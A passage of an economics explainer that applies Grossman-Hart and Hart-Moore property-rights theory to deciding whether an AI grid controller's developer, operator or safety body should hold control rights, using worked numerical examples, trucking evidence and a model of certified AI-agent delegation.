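If a default can shift £40,000 a day from one party to the other, both will take that into account before they invest. A developer that expects to lose every later argument about its controller has little reason to spend months fitting it to one particular grid. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, analysed how this effect depends on who holds the residual control right. Their results concern firms, so applying them to a developer and a safety body is an inference. The grid numbers are invented.

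### The order of events

The model has two parties and a fixed sequence.

1. The parties sign a contract. They cannot specify the later decisions in it, so it settles only who will hold the right to make them and what one party pays the other at the start.
2. Each party chooses how much to invest. The investments are *non-contractible*: the parties cannot write them into an agreement that an outsider could enforce, or could do so only at too high a cost.
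3. The uncovered case appears. Both parties see it, and each knows what the other has invested.
4. They bargain over what to do. If the talks fail, whoever holds the right decides alone, and each party receives its disagreement payoff.
5. The parties carry out the decision and collect their payoffs.

Grossman and Hart assume that bargaining costs nothing and that either side can pay the other any sum. The right to decide therefore affects only how the parties divide the value of an agreement and, through that division, what they invested earlier. These assumptions fit talks about a permanent amendment some weeks after a shortage much better than they fit the night of the shortage.

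The assumption that investments are non-contractible is essential. Grossman and Hart show that if the parties could contract on either the investments or the later decisions, they could reach the best outcome under any owner. An agreement can require 500 hours of testing, and an auditor can check the timesheets, but it is much harder to require testers to look hard for a failure that nobody has thought of. Only the effort that a contract cannot secure affects who should hold the right to decide.

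### Why a breakdown that never happens still matters

Suppose that an agreement over the uncovered case is worth V to the two parties together, and that the developer's disagreement payoff is x and the safety body's is y. If they split the gain from agreeing, V − x − y, equally, as in the earlier table of defaults, the developer receives

x + ½(V − x − y) = ½(V + x − y).

The safety body receives ½(V + y − x). By this time both have already paid for their investments.

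When the developer decides how much to invest, it compares the cost of one more unit with half of what the unit adds to V plus half of what it adds to x. The term y drops out because the developer's investment does not change what the safety body could get alone. To get the best joint result, the developer would have to count everything the unit adds to V. Instead, it gives half the weight to what it would get if the talks broke down, although Grossman and Hart emphasise that they never do.

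Holding the right usually makes x rise faster with investment, because the holder can use its own work even without a deal. A party without the right may get nothing if the talks fail, in which case a deal gives it only half of the benefit of its investment, though it pays the whole cost. One party can gain the right only if the other loses it, so encouraging one to invest discourages the other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written for the Nobel prize that Hart shared with Bengt Holmström, derives this trade-off from the same two-party formula.

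### A developer and a safety body

This example returns to the grid but leaves out the operator. The developer invests an amount d in adapting its controller to this grid, and the safety body invests e in tests designed for it. These investments cost d²/2 and e²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. An agreement over the uncovered case is worth V = 6d + 4e, with all values in millions of pounds.

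If the talks fail, the party without the right to decide gets nothing. A developer that holds the right gets 4d, because it can run the controller on its own terms and still benefit from most of the adaptation. A safety body that holds it gets 2e, perhaps by using its tests to set up a simpler backup.

With costs of this form, a party whose share rises by 5 for each unit it invests will stop at 5 units. The investments then follow from the shares:

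- **The developer decides.** Its share is ½(6d + 4e + 4d) = 5d + 2e, so it chooses d = 5. The safety body's share is ½(6d + 4e − 4d) = d + 2e, so it chooses e = 2.
- **The safety body decides.** The developer's share is ½(6d + 4e − 2e) = 3d + e, so it chooses d = 3. The safety body's share is ½(6d + 4e + 2e) = 3d + 3e, so it chooses e = 3.
- **Each has a veto.** Neither can do anything alone, so both disagreement payoffs are zero and each share is 3d + 2e. The developer chooses d = 3 and the safety body e = 2.

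For comparison, the ideal investments maximise 6d + 4e − d²/2 − e²/2, which gives d = 6 and e = 4.

| Who decides | d | e | Developer's payoff after costs | Safety body's payoff after costs | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 6 | 4 | – | – | 26 |
| Developer | 5 | 2 | 16.5 | 7 | 23.5 |
| Safety body | 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 21 |
| Each has a veto | 3 | 2 | 8.5 | 11 | 19.5 |

No allocation of control rights reaches the ideal, but developer control comes closest. Although it weakens the safety body's incentive to test, adaptation is worth more than testing in this example.

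Mutual vetoes produce the smallest total payoff because they leave both parties with nothing to fall back on, even though they may look like a fair compromise. The safety body would still prefer them to developer control, since its own payoff would be 11 instead of 7. A party that insists on a veto may therefore be acting sensibly for itself while reducing the combined payoff by £4 million.

Now suppose the data centres' reactions are hard to predict, so testing matters more. Each unit of testing adds 10 to the value of an agreement, and a safety body that holds the right gets 6e if the talks fail. The ideal is now d = 6 and e = 10, with a surplus of 68. If the developer decides, the parties choose d = 5 and e = 5, and the surplus is 55. If the safety body decides, they choose d = 3 and e = 8, and the surplus is 61.5. The ranking has reversed, although nothing about the developer's work has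 changed.

### The general rule and its exceptions

The usual summary of the theory, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also gives, is that ownership should go to the party that makes the most important non-contractible investment. The grid example shows more exactly what "important" has to mean. Let a be what one unit of a party's investment adds to an agreement, and r what it adds to that party's disagreement payoff when the party holds the right. With these costs, and compared with mutual vetoes, giving the party the right raises the total surplus by

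r(2a − r)/8.

For the developer, a = 6 and r = 4, so the gain is 4. For the safety body, a = 4 and r = 2 in the first version, so the gain is 1.5. In the second version, the safety body has a = 10 and r = 6, so the gain is 10.5.

If testing is worth 10 per unit but r stays at 2, the safety body's gain is 4.5, slightly more than the developer's 4. If r falls to 1, the developer should hold the right even though each unit of testing is worth much more than each unit of adaptation. Giving a party the right is useful only if its investment matters and holding the right changes how much it invests. A safety body that could order a controller to stop but had no other use for its tests would have little more incentive to test if it held the right.

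The party with the right to decide can also invest too much. In Grossman and Hart's general model, a party with control can plan for a decision that suits it better than the efficient one, and it may invest heavily in whatever benefits it most under that decision. In the grid example, a developer that expected to get the decision it preferred might put too much work into features for data centres that are also its customers. If each unit of investment added 8 to its disagreement payoff but only 6 to the value of an agreement, it would choose d = 7 when the ideal is 6. This is why Grossman and Hart cannot recommend giving one party full control even when the other's investment is irrelevant.

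They find that separate ownership works best when both firms' investments matter to a similar degree. Each firm then controls its own assets and invests a moderate amount. Separate ownership differs from mutual vetoes because each firm can still use its own assets if the talks fail. An operator and a developer would be in this position if the operator could run its switches with another controller and the developer could sell its software to another grid.

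### When one side cannot pay

The theory predicts that the parties will choose the best allocation of the right because they can divide the proceeds with a payment at the start. If the law gives the right to the safety body in the first version of the example, the developer would gain 9 from acquiring it and the safety body would lose 6.5 from giving it up. Any payment from the developer between those amounts would leave both better off.

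A public safety body cannot sell its authority to the company it supervises, and most people would call such a payment a bribe. If the developer starts with the right to decide instead, the safety body in the second version would have to pay at least £17 million for control that is worth £23.5 million to it. A body without that money in its budget could not buy the right, and the parties would lose £6.5 million of surplus. Because bargaining can't be relied on to put the right in the best place, whoever drafts the approval law or the first contract has to do so.

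A similar problem arises in finance, where an entrepreneur often has no money to buy back control from an investor. In his Nobel lecture, Hart describes a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which the solution is to let control depend on events. The entrepreneur decides when the personal benefits of running the firm are large relative to profits, and the investor decides when profits matter more. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found such clauses in venture capital contracts. The venture capitalist could take control of the board if the start-up's earnings or net worth fell below a stated level, and gave up most control rights if the firm did very well.

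A grid agreement could work the same way. The developer might decide routine cases the specification did not cover while the controller performed well, and the safety body might take over after a monitor raised an alarm or lost supply passed a threshold. Both sides would have to be able to verify the trigger, or they would argue about whether control had moved.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected that a cleverer contract could make the allocation of decision rights irrelevant. Hart also later came to doubt how much of organisational life the original model explains. A critical overview on VoxEU quotes him and John Moore as saying that the emphasis on non-contractible investments "seems overplayed". They also saw a problem with efficient renegotiation, because if the parties always bargain their way to the best decision, it is hard to see why authority or hierarchy should matter. On a grid,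 nobody can bargain during a shortage, so investment can be only part of the case for giving one party the right to decide.

### What there is to own

The standard assets in the theory are machines and buildings, which have no obvious equivalent in an AI specification, but an asset need not be physical. Grossman and Hart applied their model to an insurance agent's list of clients. An agent works to win clients who will renew their policies and is rewarded for that effort through later commissions. If the insurance company owns the list, it can raise prices or cut service, and the agent loses the renewals and the commissions. An agent who owns the list can take the clients to another insurer.

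Grossman and Hart therefore expected insurance agents to own the client list when renewals depended heavily on the agents' efforts. In American data from the 1970s and 1980s, agents who owned their lists generated about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, where policies are usually short. They generated about 12% in life insurance, which clients tend to keep however good the agent is. The pattern fits the theory, though other differences between the two businesses may also explain it.

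At least four things could play the part of the client list in an AI specification.

| Asset | What its holder can decide | What others can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the learned numbers that determine the controller's behaviour | Whether and how to retrain the controller | Train a new controller, or use a copy if they have one |
| Deployment switch | Whether the controller runs, stops or hands over to a backup | Prepare changes, but not put them into service |
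| World-model repository | Which reactions by data centres enter the set of models M | Work from their own copy, if the verifier will accept it |
| Signing key, without which the controller will not load an amendment | Whether a new rule takes effect | Draft amendments |

The signing key, like the permission to merge patches, lets its holder decide matters that nobody listed. The deployment switch is weaker because its holder can threaten to stop the controller but cannot make it cut data centres before houses. If the order of cuts were the only question likely to arise, the parties could give that one decision to the operator and would not need to assign any general right. Grossman and Hart's case for buying all the remaining rights together depends on two conditions: there are too many possible decisions to list, and each matters in a different contingency.

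According to later work by Hart and Moore, summarised by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, assets that are useless without each other should have a single owner. Suppose the developer holds the weights, the safety body holds the signing key, and solving the uncovered case requires a retrained controller. The new controller can be installed only if the developer trains it and the safety body signs it. Each therefore has a veto in effect, and in the first version of the example the surplus falls from £23.5 million to £19.5 million. Engineers may still have a good reason to separate the weights from the key, such as preventing either party from misusing the system, in which case the £4 million loss is part of the cost of that protection.

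Unlike a coal mine that supplies a power plant, a software repository can be copied, and once an operator has copied it, the developer can no longer threaten to withhold it. An agreement to give every party a current copy of the world model would therefore change the parties' disagreement payoffs without transferring ownership. Sharing a copy of a signing key, however, also gives the recipient the power to approve amendments.

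Grossman and Hart also assume that ownership alone does not let anyone observe anything new. This is doubtful for an AI controller, since whoever hosts its logs will probably see failures first. Their exception, that the right to audit may itself be a residual right, fits this case.

Engineers who want to add the data centres' reactions to the world model need electricity-use records collected for another purpose, such as billing, so someone must decide whether the engineers may use those records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares legal regimes by who decides on unforeseen uses of data. If the firm that holds the data decides, the typical risk is that it will exploit the data. If the person the data describe decides, the risks include consent fatigue and refusal by default. Requiring every data centre's consent could leave the grid's world model wrong for months.

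The contested asset is sometimes only a permission. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether a website's account holder may let an AI agent shop, book or send messages from inside the account. If the website's owner decides, it can threaten to lock the agent out after the user and the agent's maker have adapted to the site. Both expect this, so they invest less. If the user decides, the threat disappears, but the agent's maker spends too little on safety because other people bear some of the harm.

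Under the conditional right that Zhang and Xu propose, an agent that meets verifiable requirements, such as keeping audit records and limiting its demands on the site, gets protected access, and the website may refuse any other agent. In their simulations this does better than giving either side the whole decision, but the numbers are illustrative, not estimates from a real dispute. The grid case is fairly similar. A developer could hold the signing key as long as the controller met an agreed safety standard, and lose it to the safety body if the controller did not.

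### When only one party knows how to use the asset

The right to decide is worth little to a party that cannot act on it. Grossman and Hart give the example of a law firm with one lawyer and one client. If the client bought the firm, the lawyer would still be just as free to refuse a special request. Hart makes the same point about the coal mine, where an indispensable manager could demand a huge pay rise for following an order, even as an employee.

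Suppose that only the developer's engineers can modify the grid controller or run its backup. Even if the safety body formally holds the right to decide, its disagreement payoff then falls from 2e to zero. The parties choose d = 3 and e = 2, and the surplus is 19.5, the same as under mutual vetoes, while developer control still yields 23.5. The trade-off disappears because developer control is better even if the value of testing rises to 10e, with a surplus of 55 compared with 51 under safety-body control. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences states the general result that if an asset has no value without one particular party, that party should always own it.

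Taken literally, this advice would give the most control to the developer on whom everybody already depends most. But the result assumes that this dependence is fixed, and the parties can reduce it. The operator could train its own staff on the controller, the developer could deposit documented source code with a third party, and the safety body could pay another firm to maintain a working backup. Each of these would restore some of the safety body's disagreement payoff, and with it the case for giving that body the right to decide.

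A developer has a reason to resist writing good documentation, since it makes the developer easier to replace. Documentation is also a good example of a non-contractible investment. An agreement can require a 400-page manual, but it cannot easily require one that would enable a stranger to repair the controller.

### Evidence from trucks, shops and factories

The theory is hard to test because outsiders cannot measure the investments that matter. Most researchers therefore check instead whether ownership follows the pattern the theory predicts. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from American trucking, in Baker and Hubbard (2004), *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*.

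A driver who owns a truck has good reason to drive it gently, because the driver pays for the wear. If the company owns the truck, its dispatcher can look for a profitable load for the return journey and order the driver to collect it, whereas a driver who owns the truck can refuse or hold out for more money. Baker and Hubbard expected drivers to own trucks where return loads were rare and where careful driving was hard to secure in other ways, especially on long journeys.

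Two government surveys covered 19,308 trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. In 1987 drivers owned 21.1% of the trucks that usually worked more than 200 miles from base, compared with 11.8% of those that usually worked 50 to 200 miles from base. Drivers also owned 18.1% of the trucks with specialised trailers, such as those for logs or livestock, which seldom carry a return load, compared with 14.0% of the trucks with other trailers.

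Between the two surveys, companies began to fit trucks with on-board computers that recorded speed, braking and engine use, so they could check and reward careful driving. If the theory is right, this should have weakened the case for letting drivers own trucks, and the share of driver-owned trucks did fall, from 14.6% to 10.1%.

Many other things changed in those five years, so Baker and Hubbard compared narrow segments of the industry, such as long journeys with food in refrigerated vans based in California. The surveys did not follow the same trucks, but 3,676 segments appeared in both years. The main estimates came from the 426 segments that had both kinds of driver in both years. Driver ownership fell most where companies had fitted the most computers. An increase from none to 20% in the share of trucks with computers went with an 8% fall in the share of driver-owners, and a 15% fall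 on long journeys. Baker and Hubbard attribute between a quarter and a half of the decline to the computers.

Companies did not choose at random which trucks to equip, so the segments may have differed in other ways. Baker and Hubbard therefore also used differences in adoption that came from the type of cargo. Carriers of petroleum or chemicals, for instance, had extra reasons to record how their trucks ran. This method gave a somewhat larger effect. A simpler calculation over all 3,676 segments showed almost no effect, but nearly half of those segments had no driver-owners in either year, so the share of driver-owners in them could not fall.

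The study offers less direct support for the claim that ownership changes how people behave. On long journeys, company drivers whose trucks had a basic recorder got 0.29 more miles per gallon than company drivers without any computer. Among driver-owners, the difference was 0.13. This suggests that monitoring improved the driving of people who did not own their trucks, although the gap between the two figures is only weakly significant. But without computers, company drivers on medium and long journeys got about the same mileage as driver-owners, so the fuel figures do not show that ownership made drivers more careful. Carriers may have used driver-owners on the routes that were hardest on trucks, which would hide an effect, but there is not enough data to tell.

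Other industries show similar ownership patterns. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a study of British manufacturing by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, who used spending on technology as a rough measure of non-contractible investment. Manufacturers were more likely to own the production of their supplies when they spent heavily on technology, and less likely when their suppliers did. Mexican shoe retailers more often owned their shops in segments where fashions changed quickly and the choice of stock mattered most. American petrol station managers more often owned the station if it also repaired cars, work whose quality is hard to specify in a contract.

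The trucking result has a fairly direct counterpart in AI. On-board computers made drivers' effort verifiable, which reduced the need to give them control. Detailed, tamper-proof records of how a developer adapted a controller, or how a safety body tested it, could do the same. The parties could then pay for the work itself and choose who holds the right to decide for other reasons, such as who can respond fastest in a shortage.

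The direction of the change would depend on what the records could be used for. In a companion study, *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), Baker and Hubbard examined whether businesses moved goods in their own trucks or hired a haulage firm. Businesses used their own trucks more when computers monitored the drivers, because they could then supervise drivers who also had to unload and sort goods. Features that showed where a truck was and let dispatchers send it messages had the opposite effect, because haulage firms were better at finding the next load. Baker and Hubbard conclude that ownership reflects how people divide tasks as well as who needs an incentive to invest. On a grid, logs that let a safety body check the developer's work would strengthen the case for control by the safety body, while live data that helped the developer run the controller better would strengthen the case for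 leaving control with the developer.

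## Several parties, vetoes and harm to outsiders

The two-party formula no longer works once the grid operator joins the developer and the safety body, because the outcome then depends on which of them can settle a case without the others. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the theory to any number of people and assets. Applying it to the grid is again an inference, and the grid numbers are invented. Hart and Moore's model also leaves out people who are affected by a decision but take no part in it, such as households that lose power.

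### Dividing a gain among three parties

Hart and Moore divide the gain by the *Shapley value*, a rule named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Imagine that the parties enter a room one at a time in random order, and that each receives whatever its arrival adds to what the people already there could achieve. A party's Shapley value is its average receipt over all possible orders. In symbols, party i gets

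Σ p(S) × [v(S) − v(S without i)], summed over every group S that includes i.

Here v(S) is what the group S could achieve alone, and p(S) is the probability that i's arrival completes exactly that group. With n parties in total and s in the group, p(S) = (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!. Control affects v(S) because, in the model, the owner of an asset can exclude others from it, so a group can use only the assets that its members control.

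Suppose settling the uncovered case is worth £12 million and no party can achieve anything alone. The table shows whose arrival completes a group that can settle the case under each of three rules. That party collects the £12 million.

| Order of arrival | Developer and operator suffice | All three must agree | Developer needs either one of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, operator, safety body | Operator | Safety body | Operator |
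| Developer, safety body, operator | Operator | Operator | Safety body |
| Operator, developer, safety body | Developer | Safety body | Developer |
| Operator, safety body, developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Safety body, developer, operator | Operator | Operator | Developer |
| Safety body, operator, developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

If only the developer and the operator are needed, each collects in three of the six orders, so they get 6 each and the safety body gets 0. If the safety body also has a veto, each party collects in two orders and gets 4. If the developer needs only one of the other two, they compete to be its partner. The developer then collects in four orders and the others in one each, so the developer gets 8 and they get 2 each.

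### What a veto does to investment

Hart and Moore illustrate the effect on investment with the example of a yacht. A chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon, the only possible customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the consent of both the skipper and the tycoon, expects a third of the 240, or 80, and does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns it, the chef and the tycoon can hire another skipper, so the chef expects half, or 120, and learns the cuisine. The tycoon is the right owner here despite investing nothing, because the chef must reach an agreement with the tycoon in any case.

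The same thing happens to the grid developer. If each unit of its investment adds 6 to the value of a settlement, and d units cost d²/2, as in the two-party example, the ideal investment is 6. A developer that expects half of the value invests 3, one that expects a third invests 2, and one that expects two-thirds invests 4.

The operator and the safety body now invest on the same terms. Hart and Moore assume that an investment is in skill, which a party takes with it if it leaves. The table adds a fourth rule, under which any two parties can settle the case.

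| Who can settle the case | Developer invests | Operator invests | Safety body invests | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only all three together | 2 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| Developer and operator | 3 | 3 | 2 | 37 |
| Developer and either of the others | 4 | 3 | 3 | 43 |
| Any two | 4 | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| Ideal investments | 6 | 6 | 6 | 54 |

In the first two rows, the safety body invests 2 with or without its veto, because its work is useful only when the developer and the operator also take part. The veto raises the safety body's payoff after costs from 2 to 10, but it reduces the total by 7 because the other two invest less.

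Hart and Moore prove, under their assumptions, that at most one party should have a veto over an asset. No matter how the parties split into two camps, one camp should be able to use the asset, but neither can if each has a member with a veto.

Majority voting avoids this problem. It divides a settlement worth a fixed 12 into 4, 4 and 4, just as three vetoes do, but it doubles everyone's investment because each party needs only one partner to benefit from its work. Hart and Moore recommend it where a project needs more than half of a group of key people but no particular one of them. They also mention oil pipelines owned partly by the refineries that use them, with shares linked to use. Several grid operators that rely on one controller could share control over it in the same way. But a vote would achieve little if only the developer could write the amendment the majority wanted.

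The case against vetoes depends heavily on the assumption that skills leave with their owner. Suppose the safety body invests in published tests, which the others can run without it. If the developer and the operator can settle alone, the safety body earns nothing from writing tests, so it writes none and the surplus is 27. With a veto, the safety body invests 2 and the surplus is 30. Hart and Moore allow for this exception. When two people build a physical asset together, sole ownership by one may leave the other with no reason to contribute. On this reasoning, a safety body that mainly produces tests and tools has a better claim to a veto than one that mainly contributes its staff's judgement.

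Hart and Moore accept that the Shapley value is a strong assumption. In simple cases, their argument requires only that a person's share of a fixed gain be smaller when more people must agree, and most reasonable theories of bargaining have that property.

### When a party cannot pay or is absent

In all these calculations, the parties make the best joint decision once the case arises, because they can pay each other freely. Suppose the developer can handle a shortage in two ways. Option A earns it 10 but harms the public by 14. Option B earns it 4 and harms nobody. Assume for now that the safety body fully represents the public.

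If both sides can pay any amount, they choose B whoever holds the right to decide. When the developer decides, moving from A to B loses it 6 and spares the public 14 of harm, so any payment to the developer between those amounts benefits both sides. When the safety body decides, it picks B, and the developer would offer at most 6 to change to A, which is less than the 14 of harm that change would do. The right therefore affects only who pays, and if they split the gain equally, the developer ends up with 14 when it decides and 4 when the safety body does.

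Now suppose the safety body can pay at most 3. If the developer decides, B and the payment together would give it 7, so it chooses A and keeps 10. The developer earns 6 more than it would under B without a payment, while the public loses 14. If the safety body decides, it gets B without paying anything. The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, is the principle that free bargaining leads to the efficient decision whoever holds the right. As Hart points out, it fails when one party lacks the money to take part.

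People outside the negotiations have even less influence. To pay for option B in talks after a shortage, thousands of households would have to raise the money together, and each would be better off if the others paid. A developer and an operator who settle the matter between themselves will count only their own gains. The numbers in the first example's table would therefore be the same however much the settlement worth 12 harmed households.

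The safety body's veto reduced the three parties' surplus by 7, but it would be worth having if it prevented more than 7 of harm to everyone else. Whether it does depends on what the controller does by default. If the controller carries out option A until the parties agree on something else, a power to block agreements does not protect the public.

It also depends on how much the safety body cares about the harm. A body that counted less than three-sevenths of the public's loss would accept 6 from the developer and allow option A. Bribery laws forbid such a payment, but they do not stop a developer from offering other favours, such as jobs for the safety body's staff.

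### Savings that the specification does not prevent

A developer can also harm the public while obeying every term of the specification. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, studied public services, such as prisons, whose quality a contract cannot fully define. The provider can invest in improving quality or reducing costs. A private contractor has stronger incentives than a government employee to do both, but typically cuts costs too far because it ignores the damage to aspects of quality that the contract doesn't cover.

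The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains the part about cost-cutting with a simple model that fits the grid fairly well. Suppose the developer can save money by simplifying the controller so that it disconnects whole districts instead of single streets. Total lost hours stay below the cap T, but clinics now lose power along with their neighbours. Let a, between 0 and 8, measure how much the developer simplifies the controller. The developer saves 10a, and customers lose a².

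- The best choice is a = 5, which saves 50, costs customers 25 and leaves a net gain of 25.
- A developer that needs nobody's approval chooses a = 8. It saves 80, customers lose 64, and the net gain is 16.
- If a public body must approve the change and the two split the net gain, perhaps through a lower price for the controller, the developer does best by making that gain as large as possible. It chooses a = 5.

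Renegotiation cannot fix the second outcome, because by the time anyone could object, the developer has done the work, and using the simplified controller is still better by 16 than discarding it.

This version overstates the case for public control, because the only innovation it allows lowers quality. In the full model, a provider that needs the government's approval has little incentive to innovate. The better arrangement therefore depends on how much damage cost-cutting can do. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016), in *Oliver Hart*, contrasts prisons, where cost-cutting can do a lot of damage, with refuse collection, where it can do very little. Schools fall in between, because competition for pupils discourages the most damaging cuts.

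Most households cannot switch to another grid, so on this reasoning grid control is closer to prisons than to schools. Formal verification may even increase the pressure to cut aspects of quality that the specification omits, because if the verifier strictly enforces the cap on lost hours, the developer has to look for savings elsewhere.

### The party that values the result most

Under the property-rights theory, the party with the most important investment should usually be the owner. Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, find that public goods, whose benefits everyone enjoys whether or not they paid, should instead belong to the party that values those benefits more, even if the other party is the main investor.

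A small example shows how this can happen. Only the developer invests, and it works on keeping the grid's frequency stable. Each unit of work is worth 1 to the developer and 5 to the public, which the safety body represents. If talks fail while the developer has control, all of its work stays in use. If they fail while the safety body has control, only half does, because the rest requires the developer's engineers. The developer's shares follow from the two-party formula:

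- Under developer control, ½(6d + d − 5d) = d.
- Under safety-body control, ½(6d + 0.5d − 2.5d) = 2d.

With the same costs as before, the developer invests 1 when it has control and 2 when the safety body does. The developer cannot prevent the public from enjoying a stable grid, so any work that survives a breakdown in talks strengthens the safety body's position more than the developer's. Less of the work survives when the safety body has control, so the developer has more to gain from investing. The conclusion would reverse if the developer valued each unit at 5 and the public at 1, because the developer would then invest 5 under its own control and 4 under the safety body's.

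Later work supports this result only in part. In *Optimal Ownership of Public Goods Reconsidered*, Patrick Schmitz finds that it still holds under a different bargaining rule, in which a fallback affects the split only if a party would otherwise walk away. But in *Government versus private ownership of public goods*, which has almost the same title as Besley and Ghatak's paper, Schmitz finds that the best owner also depends on technology when bargaining has frictions. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2010) reaches a similar conclusion in *Nature of Human Capital, Technology and Ownership of Public Goods* for when one party may be indispensable. Both complications are likely on a grid, where talks are slow and the developer's engineers are hard to replace.

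The result also applies to only some of the controller's decisions. Everyone connected to the grid benefits from a stable frequency, and nobody can keep that benefit from a neighbour. A late place in the order of power cuts is different, because giving it to one customer means another loses power sooner.

### Control that moves with events

Permanent control by the safety body can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose that option A harms the public by 14 in severe cases but by only 3 in mild ones. In mild cases, A's total value is 7 and B's is 4. If the law forbids payments, a safety body that cares only about the public still chooses B in mild cases, which loses 3 each time. A developer that cares only about itself always chooses A, which loses 8 in each severe case. Developer control is therefore better on average if severe cases make up less than 3/11 (about 27%) of all cases, and safety-body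 control is better above that.

Making control depend on events can reduce both losses, as Aghion and Bolton proposed for entrepreneurs and investors. In their model, as Hart explains, an investor in control might pursue profit in ways that destroy the entrepreneur's personal satisfaction from running the company. The entrepreneur, like the safety body with only 3 to spend, cannot pay enough to prevent this. Profits vary more between good and bad times than personal satisfaction, which suggests the investor should have control in bad times. Otherwise, an entrepreneur might keep a failing company going when its assets would be worth far more elsewhere.

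Kaplan and Strömberg found that investors use such clauses in venture capital contracts with start-ups in information technology, software and telecommunications, but this alone does not show that the clauses improve decisions.

On the grid, if 30% of cases are severe, the average loss per case is 2.4 under permanent developer control and 2.1 under permanent safety-body control. If control instead passes to the safety body only when an alarm sounds, and the alarm catches 80% of severe cases and sounds by mistake in 10% of mild ones, the average loss falls to 0.69. Even a fairly unreliable signal can therefore be much better than giving either party permanent control, provided that no party can tamper with the signal.

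An agreement can also transfer control when a party breaks a promise. In Hart and Moore's later work on debt, as Halonen-Akatwijuka describes it, the entrepreneur keeps control while making the agreed payments and loses it on default. The venture capital clauses transfer control after poor results, even if no one has broken a promise. A grid agreement could include both kinds of trigger. A drop in frequency can transfer control within seconds, without anyone deciding who was at fault. A failure to hand over logs on time is a better trigger for a longer transfer, since the developer can avoid the transfer by keeping its promise.

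### Certification as a condition for control

Zhang and Xu combine several of these ideas in their model of AI agents that act inside a person's online account. The three parties are the user, the agent's maker and the platform that runs the website. Each makes a non-contractible investment, and they divide the gain by the Shapley value. Let V be the value of full cooperation after subtracting any harm, and let UA, UP and AP be what each pair could achieve without the third party. The payoffs before investment costs are:

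- User: (2V + UA + UP − 2AP)/6
- Maker: (2V + UA + AP − 2UP)/6
- Platform: (2V + UP + AP − 2UA)/6

Under platform control, UA is zero because the platform can lock the agent out. Under user control, the agent keeps some access even if talks fail, for example by operating the user's browser, so UA is positive. User control therefore raises the payoffs of the user and the maker by UA/6 each and lowers the platform's by UA/3. It also gives the user and the maker more reason to invest, because UA grows with their investments.

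The maker's investment, i, also reduces the expected harm from fraud, leaks of private data and overloaded systems. In the main simulation this harm is 0.15/(1 + 2i). Zhang and Xu call their conditional right certified delegation. It gives control to the user when the expected harm is at or below a published standard, and to the platform otherwise. The best standard in the simulation is 0.0305, which requires an investment of about 1.96.

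| Who controls the agent's access | Maker's investment | Welfare | Loss compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal investments | 1.89 | 10.90 | – |
| Platform | 1.01 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User | 1.08 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| User, if the agent is certified | 1.96 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

Certification does better than both alternatives when the standard requires an investment between about 1.1 and 2.9. A laxer standard has almost no effect, and a stricter one requires more investment than it is worth. Zhang and Xu also tried 14 variations of the model. The maker invested less under platform control than under user control in all of them, and certification was best in 13. The results were less consistent on which environments favour the platform and which favour the user.

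Zhang and Xu also ran illustrative versions of their simulation, loosely based on disputes between Amazon and Perplexity over shopping agents and between WeChat and Doubao over agents in a messaging service. Certification beat the better alternative by $2.8 billion a year in the Amazon case and $1.05 billion in the WeChat case, but these sums come from scaling the results to assumed values of $50 billion and $30 billion a year. In the main simulation, the printed figures for output and risk do not follow from the stated parameters, although the welfare figures do.

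The model is of limited use for studying harm to outsiders. Zhang and Xu count harm to third parties among the costs subtracted from the joint gain of the user, maker and platform, as if those three had to bear it. In practice they might ignore it, as the developer and the operator might ignore the households. The harm is also very small in the main simulation, at most 0.15 compared with a welfare of about 9. A blackout could cost the public far more than the controller earns, so a grid version would need different numbers and a party with a reason to count that cost.

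Someone also has to judge whether an agent meets the standard, and that judgment determines who has control. Zhang and Xu consider three candidates. The platform knows its own systems best, but it may use safety as an excuse to exclude competitors. A government agency has no such motive but may be slow to update its rules. Zhang and Xu prefer the third candidate, independent auditors under public oversight, when the platform competes with the makers of agents, and they accept review by the platform for low-risk uses. On a grid, platform review would mean letting the operator certify controllers that compete with its own.

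The maker would also not choose to meet the best standard. In the model with Zhang and Xu's parameters, the maker's payoff is about 1.2 if it invests enough to qualify and 1.4 if it stays uncertified, even before any fees. Zhang and Xu acknowledge the problem and suggest subsidies, lower access fees or reduced liability for certified agents.

Most of the improvement also comes from the required investment, and very little comes from the change in control. If a regulator forced the maker to invest 1.96 but let the platform keep its veto, the same equations would give welfare of about 9.8, almost as high as the 9.86 under certification. Certification works only if an auditor can verify the investment, so this result fits Grossman and Hart's point that control matters much less when the parties can contract on the investment.

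## Whether a better contract makes the allocation irrelevant

The case for choosing carefully who holds the right to decide assumes that the parties can settle almost nothing else about an uncovered case in advance. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, found an inconsistency in this idea. The standard models assume that the parties cannot describe future events well enough to write about them, yet can calculate what those events will be worth to them. They need to do this to tell how control affects the return on their investments. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, describes this as a tension between rationality and transaction costs.

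Maskin and Tirole argued that parties who can foresee their payoffs can write a contract about those payoffs and fill in the physical details later. They proved that such a contract does as well as one that describes every event, under conditions that nearly all models of incomplete contracts satisfy. If they are right, who holds the residual control right need not matter.

### A contract about payoffs

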